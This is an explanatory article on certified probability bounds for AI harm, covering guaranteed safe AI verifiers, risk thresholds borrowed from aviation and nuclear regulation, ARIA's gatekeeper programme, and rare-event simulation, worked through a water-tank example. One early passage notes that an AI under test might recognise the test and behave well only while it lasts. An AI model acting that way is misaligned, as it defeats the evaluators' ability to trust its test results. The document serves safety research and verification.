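# Can certified probability bounds guarantee catastrophe risk below tiny thresholds?

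## What does a certified bound on the probability of harm promise?

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for building AI systems with a mathematical guarantee about the harm they may do. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) introduced and defined the family. The guarantee is usually an upper limit on the probability that the system, acting in a mathematical description of its surroundings, causes an outcome its designers have forbidden. If this limit is below an agreed threshold, the system is allowed to run.

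Older branches of engineering already work this way. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, compares such bounds with the standards for jet engines and nuclear reactors, but adds that present methods cannot yet give strong assurances about the most advanced AI systems. The usual alternative is testing. In *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, Bengio points out that a test can show that an AI behaves badly, but a clean result may only mean that the testers tried the wrong things, or that the AI recognised the test and behaved well while it lasted.

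### World model, safety specification, verifier

Every proposal in the family has three parts, and a tank of water is enough to show them at work.

The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the surroundings respond to what the system does. Suppose water runs into a tank and fills a third of it every hour. A controller can signal a drain valve to open, and an open valve empties the tank. In any given hour the valve jams shut with probability 1/1000, independently of other hours. The tank starts the day empty and overflows after three hours in a row without drainage.

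The *safety specification* defines which outcomes count as harm and how probable they may be. For the tank, suppose the probability of a spill within 24 hours must not exceed one in a million. The horizon is then 24 hours, and the threshold, written τ, is one in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society set the threshold by collective deliberation.

The *verifier* checks whether a policy, the rule by which the system chooses its actions, meets the specification in the world model. Under the policy "order the valve open every hour", a spill requires three jams in a row. Any particular run of three has probability 10⁻⁹, and such a run can begin at 22 of the hours in a day. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities, so a spill has probability at most 22 × 10⁻⁹, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, and the policy passes. A policy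 that orders the valve open only every second hour fails, because a single jam is then enough for a spill and the probability rises to about one in ninety.

In serious applications, the policy is often a neural network, and the world model may be a long probabilistic program, which is code that draws random numbers as it runs. Each component still has the same role. Dalrymple and colleagues express the specification as a function that assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted set.

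They also let a world model return a set of probability distributions when choosing a single one would be overconfident. This is called nondeterminism, and the verifier must then find a bound that holds for every distribution in the set. They suggest it for human behaviour, because they doubt that anyone can model people both accurately and legibly. The tank proof above already allows for some nondeterminism. It still works if the engineers know only that the chance of a jam, whatever happened before, is between zero and 1/1000, because it uses only the upper figure.

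### From tests to proofs

Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from level 0, which offers no quantitative guarantee, to level 10. Levels 1 to 5 are kinds of testing, from ad hoc trials through standard test suites to fuzzing, in which a program keeps generating new inputs to find ones that make the system fail.

Levels 6 and 7 promise that the answer converges on the truth. A level-6 verifier would cover every possible input if it ran for ever, and level 7 adds a search that visits the most worrying regions first. But the computer has to stop at some point, and nothing at these levels reveals how far the answer then is from the truth. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* (Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of value iteration, a standard algorithm that approaches a probability by sweeping through the model again and again.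 The common practice was to stop once a sweep hardly changed the numbers, but researchers found that results obtained this way can be arbitrarily wrong.

Level 8 fixes this with a formula for how much of the space of possibilities the verifier has covered at any given time. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (Beutner, Ong and Zaiser, 2022) describes the rule an earlier tool used to turn this sort of coverage into a bound. If the explored runs have total probability at least 1 − c, and harm occurs on them with probability at most b, then the harm probability is at most b + c, because at worst every unexplored run ends in harm.

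Each hour at the tank is either jammed or clear, so a 24-hour day has about 16.8 million possible patterns. For the policy of opening the valve every hour, a verifier that checks the most likely patterns first gets the following bounds.

| Patterns checked | How many | Upper bound on the probability of a spill |
|---|---|---|
| No jams | 1 | 0.024 |
| Up to one jam | 25 | 0.00027 |
| Up to two jams | 301 | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
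| Up to three jams | 2,325 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁸ |

Every bound in the table is correct, but only the last is useful for a threshold of one in a million. In that row, b comes from the 22 three-jam patterns that spill and is about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, while c, the unchecked remainder, is about 1.0 × 10⁻⁸.

A level-9 verifier returns a sound bound, which means the true probability is at most the number it returns. The argument that gave 22 × 10⁻⁹ produced a bound of this kind, and it covered all 16.8 million patterns without listing any of them. Level 10 also requires a proof short enough for people to read and check. Dalrymple and colleagues think level 9 is enough for fully formal proofs, because checking a proof is far easier than finding one and a checker needs only a few hundred lines of code.

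They hold that strong guarantees require level 8, 9 or 10. But their definition of guaranteed safe AI is broader and includes estimates that become correct only in the limit of unlimited computation, so the label alone doesn't show which kind of guarantee a system has. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, was similarly broad. Dalrymple's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) widened the programme's machine-learning work from sound bounds to anything between levels 7 and 9. ARIA later cancelled that work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that many of the needed abilities would soon arrive anyway, according to its *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The programme's current thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), focuses first on cybersecurity. Its example of a specification is still an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome.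 The evidence for meeting a specification is a certificate, a mathematical object that may be very hard to find but is much easier to check.

### Certified bounds, statistical bounds and estimates

A *certified bound*, or sound bound, is a number that someone has proved to be at least as large as the probability of harm in the model. If the proof is correct, that probability cannot exceed the bound.

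A *statistical bound* is calculated from random runs of the model and has a small stated probability δ of being wrong. If we simulate 10,000 days at the tank, we will almost certainly see no spills. The standard calculation then gives an upper bound of 0.0003 with δ set at 5 percent. That 5 percent applies to the procedure, so people who use it repeatedly will get a bound that is too low at most one time in twenty, without knowing which time.

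The confidence behind such a bound is easy to overestimate. Dalrymple and colleagues mention an autonomous vehicle that drives a million miles without intervention, from which one may conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. If failures are independent, a vehicle with exactly that failure rate has a 37 percent chance of driving a million miles without one, so "probably" here means 63 percent confidence. At 95 percent confidence, the same evidence supports only a bound of three failures per million miles.

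Budde and colleagues surveyed ten tools that sample until they reach a requested precision, and found that only two used a method that provably achieves its stated confidence by default. Statisticians also call such a method "sound", but in a weaker sense than in "sound bound". The textbook interval, which relies on the bell curve, shrinks to the single point zero when no run ends in harm. If catastrophes are rare, this can easily happen even though their probability is above zero.

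An *estimate* is a number meant to be close to the harm probability, with no guarantee of whether it is too high or too low. After 10,000 clean days, the natural estimate for the tank is zero, which understates the risk. Estimates can also be wrong without users having any way to notice. Beutner and colleagues ran two standard sampling methods on a short program about a lost pedestrian who takes random steps until reaching home. The task was to infer how far from home the pedestrian started. The two methods produced clearly different histograms. GuBPI, Beutner and colleagues' tool for computing certified lower and upper bounds, took 84 minutes on the problem, and its bounds ruled out one of the histograms, which had taken about an hour to produce.

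The condition "if the proof is correct" also matters, because guaranteed bounds can be wrong. On one benchmark, an earlier tool returned a guaranteed interval from 0.3365 to 0.3848, while GuBPI returned one from 0.4137 to 0.4138. The intervals don't overlap, so at least one guarantee was false. A simulation with a million samples was consistent with GuBPI's interval.

### How loose may a bound be?

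A sound bound is easy to produce if it doesn't have to be tight. The number 1 is a sound upper bound on every probability, and on another benchmark in the same comparison, the earlier tool certified that a probability was at most 3.0956. Producing a tight bound takes more effort. Tightness can be measured by absolute error, which is the difference between the bound and the true probability, or by relative error, which is that difference divided by the true probability.

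GuBPI's results show that a narrow interval can still be too wide to check a tiny threshold. One of its intervals runs from 0.6134 to 0.6135, which is excellent precision because it fixes the probability to within one part in six thousand. Another has the same width, 0.0001, but runs from 0.0000 to 0.0001. It is useless for a threshold τ of one in a million because its upper end is 100τ, so the event might be impossible or fifty times likelier than the specification allows.

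How tight, then, does a bound have to be? Write p for the true harm probability in the model. To certify that p ≤ τ, a verifier needs an upper bound U with

p ≤ U ≤ τ.

The left-hand inequality is soundness and the right-hand one is success. Together they allow U to exceed p by any factor up to τ/p. This ratio is the *slack*, and most of the later discussion of particular methods depends on it. If the threshold τ is one in a million, a system with a true harm probability of 10⁻¹² can be certified with a bound that is a million times too high. A system with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ also meets the threshold, but proving it requires a bound within a factor of two of the true value.

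The tank's true probability of harm is just under 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which gives a slack of about 45. Checking 301 patterns was not enough because it produced a bound 91 times the true probability, which exceeds that slack. Checking 2,325 patterns produced a bound only 1.5 times the true probability.

The slack created by a safer design helps a great deal when a method's error is multiplicative, but very little when it is additive. If a method overshoots by a fixed amount ε, so that U = p + ε, then ε can be at most τ − p. This limit is almost 10⁻⁶ for the system at 10⁻¹² and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the system at 5 × 10⁻⁷, so a true risk half a million times lower only doubles the allowable error. An additive method therefore has to resolve probabilities about as small as τ, however safe the system is. If a method instead overshoots by a factor K, so that U = Kp, then K can be as large as a million for the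 safer system but only 2 for the other.

Nobody knows p beforehand, so nobody knows the slack. When U comes out above τ, the system may be dangerous or the method may be loose, and U alone isn't enough to tell which. Budde and colleagues therefore allow three answers when they compare an interval with a threshold: yes if its upper end is at or below the threshold, no if its lower end is at or above it, and unknown otherwise. Engineers can still try to build in slack. For example, a taller tank that spills only after four jams in a row has a harm probability of about 2.1 × 10⁻¹¹ and a slack of nearly 50,000.

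Within its model, a sound but loose bound never lets an unsafe system through, but it also blocks safe behaviour. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, measured this loss in a toy setting, a gambling machine with ten arms that explodes when a payout is too large. Their guardrail forbade an action if any sufficiently plausible theory of the machine made an explosion too likely. At the most cautious settings, the guardrail rejected almost everything, so the player rarely died but also rarely won. Bengio lists as an open problem how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it.

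### In the model and in the world

For every certified bound, we need to ask whether anyone can compute it tightly enough within the model in reasonable time, and whether it holds in the real world.

The proof for the tank assumed that jams are independent. A frost that blocks the valve for a whole morning would break that assumption and cause a spill, though the theorem would still be true. The engineers could drop the assumption and keep only the claim that each hour, taken by itself, has a 1/1000 chance of a jam. The expected number of jams in a day is then 0.024, and a spill requires at least three jams, so the probability of a spill is at most 0.024/3 = 0.008. No better bound is possible without further assumptions, because jams might in fact come in threes. Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues (2026) take a similarly cautious approach in *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification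 for AI Agents*. They bound the probability that an AI agent violates a security policy, whatever the correlations between uncertain components such as a fallible detector of personal data. Allowing for any correlation makes a bound more likely to hold in practice, but it can also make it much harder to get the bound below τ. For the tank, it raises the bound by a factor of about 360,000.

Another approach is to consider many candidate world models and base the bound on the most pessimistic plausible one. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues does this to bound the true probability of harm. But the bound holds only with a certain probability, and only if the true model was among the candidates from the start. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves under stated assumptions that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor.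 The paper acknowledges that it measures danger against the Bayesian posterior, which is what an ideal reasoner would believe given the prior and the available data, rather than against how the world behaves. The guarantee therefore does not cover a hazard that is reflected in neither the prior nor the data.

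## Why one in a million, and what happens to that number over time and at scale?

The one-in-a-million threshold for the tank is a convenient round number. Dalrymple and colleagues propose no figure, but they argue that AI systems in critical roles should meet standards at least as strict as those for aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices. Regulators of aircraft and reactors do use numbers, each with a unit, such as a flight hour or a reactor-year. The long-run risk that a threshold allows depends on the unit as much as on the figure.

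### Targets in aviation and nuclear power

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US aviation regulator's guidance for makers of large aircraft, gives a limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour for each "catastrophic failure condition", meaning a fault or combination of faults that would kill several people and normally destroy the aircraft. Such a condition must be so unlikely that nobody expects it during the whole working life of all aircraft of that type. The limits are looser for less severe outcomes, at about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour if a few passengers could die or suffer serious injury, and 10⁻⁵ if the result is physical distress and possibly injuries.

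The figure began as a share of the total accident risk allowed for an aircraft's systems. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, all the systems on an aircraft together should cause less than one accident in 10 million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. If a typical large aircraft has a hundred failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. Europe's regulators admitted in older guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, that they had assumed the hundred arbitrarily.

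On these figures, the allowed risk for a ten-hour flight is one in a million. The risk adds up across a fleet, which spends far longer in the air. If all aircraft of one type fly 100 million hours between them, a single failure condition at its limit has about a 10 percent chance of ever occurring, which fits the FAA's wording. A hundred conditions at their limits would cause about ten accidents.

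Nuclear power shows the same effect of scale. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a benchmark of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for damage to a reactor's core. A reactor that just met this benchmark would average one such accident every 10,000 years. But the world has roughly 400 reactors, and if they all just met the benchmark, there would be one about every 25 years.

An AI developer who adopted 10⁻⁹ would be attempting more than aviation does, because the aviation figure mostly covers parts that break. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on mistakes by flight crews or mechanics. If a failure is easy to recognise and the workload is reasonable, analysts may assume that people respond correctly. The calculation also doesn't show that engineers designed a complex system correctly. Exhaustive testing of such a system may be impossible, so the FAA accepts evidence of a disciplined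 development process. With AI, the worry is often that a system will run exactly as built and make a dangerous choice.

The FAA also does not rely on the calculation alone. With narrow exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. In one worked example, a hidden fault has a probability of 0.004 and the failure that would make it deadly has a probability of 2.5 × 10⁻⁷, giving a combined probability of 10⁻⁹. The design is still rejected because the probability of this kind of hidden fault may not exceed 0.001. A policy that qualifies because its certified bound is below τ does not have to pass a second test like this unless the specification includes one.

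### Thresholds for AI

Some prominent rules for AI describe a catastrophe without setting an acceptable probability for it. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels, in the 2023 version that Dalrymple and colleagues use, classify systems by capability, such as whether a system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse. Dalrymple and colleagues compare these levels to the safety integrity levels in industrial standards. One such standard, IEC 61508, sets a permitted failure rate for each level, but the AI levels don't. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophe by its size (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage), but its only test for likelihood is that the risk be foreseeable and material.

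The theses behind ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme are no more specific about the threshold. In the first, Dalrymple wrote it as "≤p%" without giving a value for p, and Ammann gave no figure in the second.

A single figure for all harms would make little sense. At one in a million per year, a disaster that kills 100 people accounts for 0.0001 expected deaths a year, while one that kills all eight billion people accounts for 8,000. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a better tool, the societal risk curve, which limits how often events of each magnitude may happen per year.

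The figure also depends on what counts as harm by the AI. Both theses give the example of a bound on harm relative to a world in which the AI does nothing. Such a bound doesn't count accidents that would have happened without the controller. In the tank example, if the controller does nothing, the valve stays shut and the tank overflows after three hours. No policy could cause a spill that would not have happened anyway, so every policy would meet every threshold.

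### What became of Safeguarded AI

In his first thesis, published in early 2024, Dalrymple asked for a guarantee that the probability of harm is below p for every member of an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. This is much stronger than a bound for one starting condition. The tank proof assumed that the day begins with an empty tank. If the tank might begin two-thirds full, a single jam in the first hour is enough to cause a spill, and the worst-case probability rises from 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ to about 10⁻³.

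The plan was to build a "gatekeeper", an AI safeguard that would let another system operate only within proven limits, and to demonstrate it on something like a power grid or a supply chain. Dalrymple also had a political goal. Rival powers might find it rational to wait if the work could make superhuman AI safe to use in less than 15 years and deliver more than 5 percent of unconstrained AI's value in the meantime.

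The programme has changed considerably. In November 2025, close to the application deadline, ARIA cancelled the competition for its main machine-learning grant. Dalrymple told ARIA's interviewer that it would probably have ended without a winner. ARIA redirected the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for writing and checking proofs, and dropped a planned second round of projects on physical systems. On its programme page, ARIA explains that it had hoped to show a safer way of deploying AI than a general-purpose chat interface, on the hypothesis that developers might not make high-risk, dual-use AI openly available. It considers that hypothesis false. Ammann adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

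The remaining £59 million programme runs until the end of 2027. Eight cybersecurity projects share £22 million of it, with targets ranging from containing AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Ammann hopes to move on to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools mature.

This change matters for thresholds because a security proof often shows that something never happens, for example that no input lets an attacker read a protected key. The probability of harm in the model is then zero, and it stays zero over any number of inputs, years or devices. The remaining risk is that the assumptions about the attacker or the hardware are wrong. Power grids and medical devices will still need upper bounds on the probability of harm, because chance affects how they behave. Their risk is above zero, so someone has to decide how much to accept.

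### Dividing the budget

Suppose society accepts a total risk of one in a million from a system that will make a million decisions. Splitting that risk equally allows each decision a risk of 10⁻¹². By the same addition rule as in the tank proof, this keeps the total risk within one in a million, whether or not the harms are independent.

It can be stricter than necessary, though. If a million copies of one neural network share a flaw that makes them all fail together or not at all, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of failing, then the chance of any failure is also one in a million. If the failures were independent, it would be 63 percent. The expected number of failures is one in both cases, but a million simultaneous failures may be far worse than occasional isolated ones. A threshold on the probability of any harm doesn't account for how many failures happen together, but a societal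 risk curve can.

Even a risk of 10⁻¹² per decision adds up quickly in a large AI service. A service that makes a billion decisions a day makes a million every 86 seconds. If each decision really carries an independent 10⁻¹² risk of harm, the chance of harm is 31 percent within a year and reaches 50 percent in just under two years.

No fixed risk is small enough for an unlimited horizon. If the chance of harm at every step is at least ε, whatever happened before, then the chance of getting through n steps unharmed is at most

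(1 − ε)ⁿ,

which shrinks towards zero as n grows. An *upper* bound of ε per step is a different matter. It doesn't imply that harm will come, since the true risk may be much lower or even zero. It just stops being useful. After 1/ε steps the bounds add up to 1, and everyone knew already that the probability was at most 1.

A system could run indefinitely within a fixed risk budget if the risk allowed each year shrank fast enough. If the first year gets half of a one-in-a-million budget, the second a quarter, the third an eighth and so on, the total never exceeds one in a million. But the twentieth year then gets about 10⁻¹² and the thirtieth about 10⁻¹⁵. Engineers probably couldn't keep making a working system twice as safe every year, let alone keep proving it. A more realistic plan is to retire the system before it uses up its budget.

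The tank gives a sense of the timescales. If the operators empty it every night, its daily risk of 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ adds up to one in a million after about 45 days. That is the slack of 45 from the one-day calculation, spent one day at a time. The taller tank, which spills only after four jams in a row, would last about 130 years. Slack can therefore pay for a longer horizon or for a looser bound, but the same slack can't pay for both. (Some certificates bound the risk over a whole horizon at once, so nobody has to add it up step by step.)

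Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an AI system for a limited time, after which it must pass verification again, shut down, or switch to a safe mode. Each proof then covers a shorter period and is easier to find, and engineers get a chance to correct the world model, whose errors can build up with every step. But the risk adds up across renewals. If each monthly verification allows a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe, the total may reach 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ in a year and 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ in ten years.

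Considering only the coming month's risk is a sensible way to decide on a single renewal, since the earlier months are over. But the decision to start a practice that will go on for decades should take into account the total risk, which can look unacceptable even when the risk at each renewal looks acceptable.

### Per action, per year or per lifetime

The next table compares four readings of "one in a million" for a system that takes one consequential action every minute for 20 years. It assumes the risks are independent and equal, and the system uses its whole risk allowance.

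| One in a million per | Allowance per action | Chance of harm in one year | Chance of harm in 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| action | 10⁻⁶ | 0.41 | 0.99997 |
| hour | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.0087 | 0.16 |
| year | 1.9 × 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20-year lifetime | 9.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁶ |

The risk allowed per action differs by a factor of about ten million between the first and last rows. A limit per action suits a guardrail that approves or rejects actions one at a time, like the one Bengio and colleagues tested on the gambling machine, but it doesn't usefully limit the total risk unless someone also caps the number of actions. A limit per year makes it easier to compare AI with other hazards. For a catastrophe that can happen only once, such as human extinction, the lifetime figure is the relevant one, because a low annual risk can add up to a high total over many years.

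Averaging risk over a whole flight can also hide a short period of high risk. For failures that matter only in one phase of a flight, the FAA has manufacturers divide the risk per flight by one hour, however long the flight lasts. Suppose a failure that matters only during landing has a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁹ per flight. Averaged over a ten-hour flight, that is 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, comfortably within the aviation limit. Under the FAA's rule, it is 5 × 10⁻⁹ per hour, five times the limit, which is too high even though the FAA may let a calculation exceed the limit by a factor of three. An AI system that makes thousands of harmless decisions for every dangerous one would need a similar rule.

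The total risk also depends on how many systems there are. The FAA's objective is that a catastrophic failure should not be expected on any large aircraft covered by the rule, but in practice it judges each aircraft type separately. If a thousand AI developers each ran a system with an annual catastrophe risk of one in a million, the combined risk could be as high as one in a thousand per year, even though every developer was within the limit. Only an authority that oversees all of them could divide a shared risk budget among them.

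Dalrymple and colleagues favour setting the threshold by collective deliberation, and point out that in other safety-critical industries the regulator and the public can challenge a developer's assumptions. Ammann leaves the decision to the people affected and is looking for bargaining methods that work even when their preferences are only partly known. There is good reason not to let developers set the threshold, since they collect most of the profit from a risky deployment and bear only a small part of the harm. The same applies to the unit, the time horizon and the number of systems that share the risk budget, because a developer who could choose these freely could make almost any threshold easy to meet.

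## Why not run the model millions of times and count?

A world model that draws random numbers is also a simulator. Engineers can run a policy in it many times and count how often harm occurs. They don't need to understand how the policy works, and the number of runs they need doesn't grow with the size of the policy's neural network or the number of variables in the world model.

These runs, unlike tests of the real system, use the same world model as a proof would, so any error in that model would affect both the count and the proof.

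### What harmless runs show

Suppose the harm probability is p and the runs are independent. The chance that all N runs are harmless is (1 − p)ᴺ, which is at most e^(−pN). If p were larger than ln(1/δ)/N, this chance would be below δ. After N harmless runs we can therefore state, with confidence 1 − δ, that

p ≤ ln(1/δ)/N.

For a threshold of one in a million and 95 percent confidence, ln 20 is about 3, so 3 million harmless runs are enough.

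A 5 percent chance of passing an unsafe system is large compared with a threshold of one in a million. Reducing that chance, δ, to one in a million takes about 14 million runs, less than five times as many as a δ of 5 percent requires, because the number of runs depends on δ only through a logarithm. But lowering the threshold by a factor of a thousand takes a thousand times as many runs.

For a single deployment, the test is also stronger than the 5 percent suggests. The chance that a system passes N runs and then does harm the first time it is used is p(1 − p)ᴺ, which is never more than about 1/(eN), whatever p is. For 3 million runs, that is 1.2 × 10⁻⁷. A system dangerous enough to do harm would probably have failed the test. (A developer who keeps submitting systems gets many chances, of course.)

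A system that meets the threshold can still fail the test. The tank, with its slack of 45, gets through 3 million runs without a spill 94 percent of the time, but a system with a harm probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷ gets through without harm only 22 percent of the time. A longer test that tolerates some harmful runs makes such failures less likely. Under the binomial distribution, a test of 30 million runs can allow up to 20 harmful ones at 95 percent confidence, and the second system passes it about 92 percent of the time.

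Measuring p takes far more runs than bounding it. The fraction of harmful runs has variance p(1 − p)/N, and dividing by p² gives a relative variance of about 1/(Np) when p is small. A typical error of 10 percent means a relative variance of 0.01, which takes 100/p runs, or 10⁸ when p is one in a million. The tank would need about 4.5 billion runs. If an absolute error of 0.01 is acceptable, 20,000 runs are enough to estimate any probability at 95 percent confidence. A proof that the problem is hard therefore has to concern tiny probabilities or the demand for certainty.

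### Making the rare event common

Importance sampling gets more information out of each run by changing the probabilities in the simulator and then correcting for the change. For the tank, we could raise the chance of a jam from 1/1000 to 1/10 per hour. About 2 percent of simulated days would then end in a spill.

Each spill gets a weight, which is the probability of that day's pattern in the original model divided by its probability in the altered one. For a day with three jams and 21 clear hours, the weight is

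(0.001/0.1)³ × (0.999/0.9)²¹ ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁶.

The estimate is the sum of the weights divided by the total number of days. In 40,000 days we would expect nearly 800 spills. About 96 of them would have exactly three jams, and these contribute almost all of that sum. The estimate comes out near 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, with a typical error of 10 percent. Plain counting would need 4.5 billion runs, rather than 40,000, to get the same error.

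Multilevel splitting, or subset simulation, keeps the original probabilities and approaches the rare event in stages. For the tank, the stages could be one-third full, two-thirds full and overflowing:

1. Simulate 200,000 days and save the state whenever the tank first becomes one-third full. This happens on about 4,700 days.
2. Start 200,000 new runs from randomly chosen copies of those saved states. About 190 reach two-thirds full, and we save these states too.
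3. Start another 200,000 runs from copies of these. About 190 overflow.

Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.0237 × 0.00097 × 0.00096, or about 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, again with an error of roughly 10 percent. The tank is an awkward case because its later stages are so unlikely. Engineers usually choose stages that about one run in ten completes. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) calculate in *SCARCE* that estimating a probability of 10⁻⁵ with such stages takes about 10⁵ runs, compared with 10⁷ for plain counting.

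### The route nobody sampled

Both methods require someone to know roughly how harm happens. Suppose the tank's drain pipe can also clog for a whole day, with probability 2 × 10⁻⁶, making the tank overflow whatever the valve does. The true probability of harm is now twice the threshold.

The importance sampler makes jams common but leaves clogs as rare as before. Its 40,000 runs have a 92 percent chance of containing no clog, and the estimate is then 2.2 × 10⁻⁸, which is about 90 times too low despite an apparent error of 10 percent. The splitting calculation misses the clogs two times in three and then gives the same wrong answer. Plain counting with 3 million runs would include about six clogs on average, and would miss them all only once in 400 attempts.

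Arief, Bai and colleagues proved in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021) that this can happen without any warning in the data. In their theorem, harm occurs when a bell-curve variable is either very high or very low, and the importance sampler concentrates on the high values. Suppose harm means more than 5 standard deviations above the mean or more than 4.5 below it. The true probability is 3.7 × 10⁻⁶, but if the sampler is centred on 5, its estimate settles at 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, which is below one in a million. After 10,000 runs the apparent error is about 2 percent. The sampler would find the lower region only if it drew a value at least 9.5 standard deviations below its centre.

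Importance sampling is still unbiased, meaning its average over endless repetitions is correct. In the tank example, a run with a clog and no jams has a weight of about 12, and one such run lifts the whole estimate to 0.0003. These rare, huge overestimates balance the usual underestimates, but someone who does the calculation only once will usually get an underestimate. *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation* (2021) gives a milder example, in which ignoring the less important route makes the estimate about 46 percent too low with probability almost 1. It calls for better ways to detect such errors.

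Another difficulty with splitting is that someone must choose how to measure progress towards harm. Rolland and Simonnet (2014), in *Statistical behavior of adaptive multilevel splitting algorithms in simple models*, found that even with two degrees of freedom, the results can depart significantly from theory unless this measure is the optimal one. But the optimal measure is the probability of reaching the rare event from each state, which is what we wanted to compute. Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, recommend trying several measures until the resulting confidence intervals overlap. This is a sensible check, although the simulations could all miss the same route to harm.

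### Can rare-event simulation give an upper bound?

Some guarantees give only a lower bound on the risk, but showing that a system is safe requires an upper bound. Wang and colleagues developed a version of splitting that learns its measure of progress from data, and they proved that with probability 1 − δ the estimate is at most 1/δ times the true value. At 95 percent confidence, the estimate is at most 20 times the true value, but the guarantee doesn't limit how far the estimate may fall below it.

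Arief and colleagues designed a method, Deep-PrAE, that should overestimate the risk rather than underestimate it. It assumes that if an input is harmful, every input at least as extreme in all respects is harmful too. For example, if one pattern of braking by the car in front causes a crash, harder braking must cause one too. Under this assumption, a single harmless run shows that every input no more extreme in any respect is also harmless. Deep-PrAE counts all remaining inputs as harmful, so the total probability of those inputs can't be lower than p.

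The boxes have a boundary with many corners, which makes the enlarged set inefficient to sample. Deep-PrAE trains a neural network to produce a smoother boundary, then adjusts that boundary until everything the network classifies as harmless lies inside the boxes. An optimisation program then finds the most likely point in each part of the enlarged set, so that importance sampling can cover every part.

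Under this assumption and some technical conditions, the result is no lower than (1 − ε)p with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of runs grows only as a polynomial in log(1/p), rather than in proportion to 1/p. The theorem gives this growth rate but not the number of runs a particular problem needs.

Arief and colleagues tried the method on four problems:

- In a two-dimensional problem with two routes to the rare event, one setting had a true probability of 4.1 × 10⁻²⁴. A simple version of the cross-entropy method, which tunes an importance sampler automatically, found one route and came out about 50 percent too low, usually with a reported error under 5 percent. Splitting was 30 to 40 percent too low. Deep-PrAE's upper bounds were above the truth.
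- The second problem was to find the probability, about 1.18 × 10⁻⁸, of landing outside a five-dimensional ball. The event can happen in every direction, so no finite list of routes is complete. Cross-entropy was again too low and looked precise, while Deep-PrAE stayed above the truth.
- For a ten-step random walk, Deep-PrAE's bounds were at most 2.5 times the true probability, using 30,000 runs. A system with a slack of 2.5 could pass with a bound like that.
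- In the last problem, an automated car followed a human driver for 60 seconds, and 15 random actions determined how the human drove. Arief and colleagues report that 1,000 runs, taking about 400 seconds, were enough to check whether the crash probability was below 10⁻⁸. Plain counting would have taken 3.7 months.

The driving result is the most impressive and also the least secure. The plain-counting runs produced no crashes, so there was no true value to compare the result with. Arief and colleagues supported their assumption about the shape of the harmful set with two-dimensional slices through the 15-dimensional space, and they say only that this problem comes close to satisfying it. If harder braking by the car in front sometimes prevents a crash, a "cleared" box may contain crashes.

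Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, make no assumption about shape. They draw a fraction α of the runs from a region where they expect failures and the rest from the original distribution. This caps each run's weight at 1/(1 − α), which lets them prove an upper bound on the failure probability for any finite number of runs. On a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, a million runs gave an upper bound of 0.0138 for a failure probability of about 0.0137, compared with 0.0143 for the ordinary binomial bound.

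The improvement doesn't hold at tiny thresholds. Even if no run fails, the bound of Dietrich and colleagues includes the term 7 ln(2/δ)/(3(1 − α)(N − 1)). Getting that term below one in a million at 95 percent confidence takes more than 8 million runs, compared with 3 million for plain counting.

Choosing the runs more cleverly could not reduce the number needed very far without an assumption about where harm lies. For example, suppose the inputs fall into a million equally probable regions and harm fills one of them, chosen at random. N runs can test at most N regions, so finding the harmful one with 95 percent probability takes at least 950,000 runs. A method that needs fewer must use information about the system beyond what the runs alone provide.

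### When counting is enough

Counting works well when the threshold is around one in a million, the simulator takes little compute, the policy and starting distribution are fixed, every uncertain choice has a probability, and the horizon is finite, so that each run ends. There is then little reason to insist on a proof, because after 14 million runs without a catastrophe, a bug in the simulator is a more likely source of error than bad luck.

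Engineers must either choose the policy before the test or correct for choosing it afterwards. If they test 1,000 candidates and want 95 percent confidence that no unsafe one passes, each candidate needs δ = 0.05/1000, which raises the number of runs per candidate from 3 million to about 10 million.

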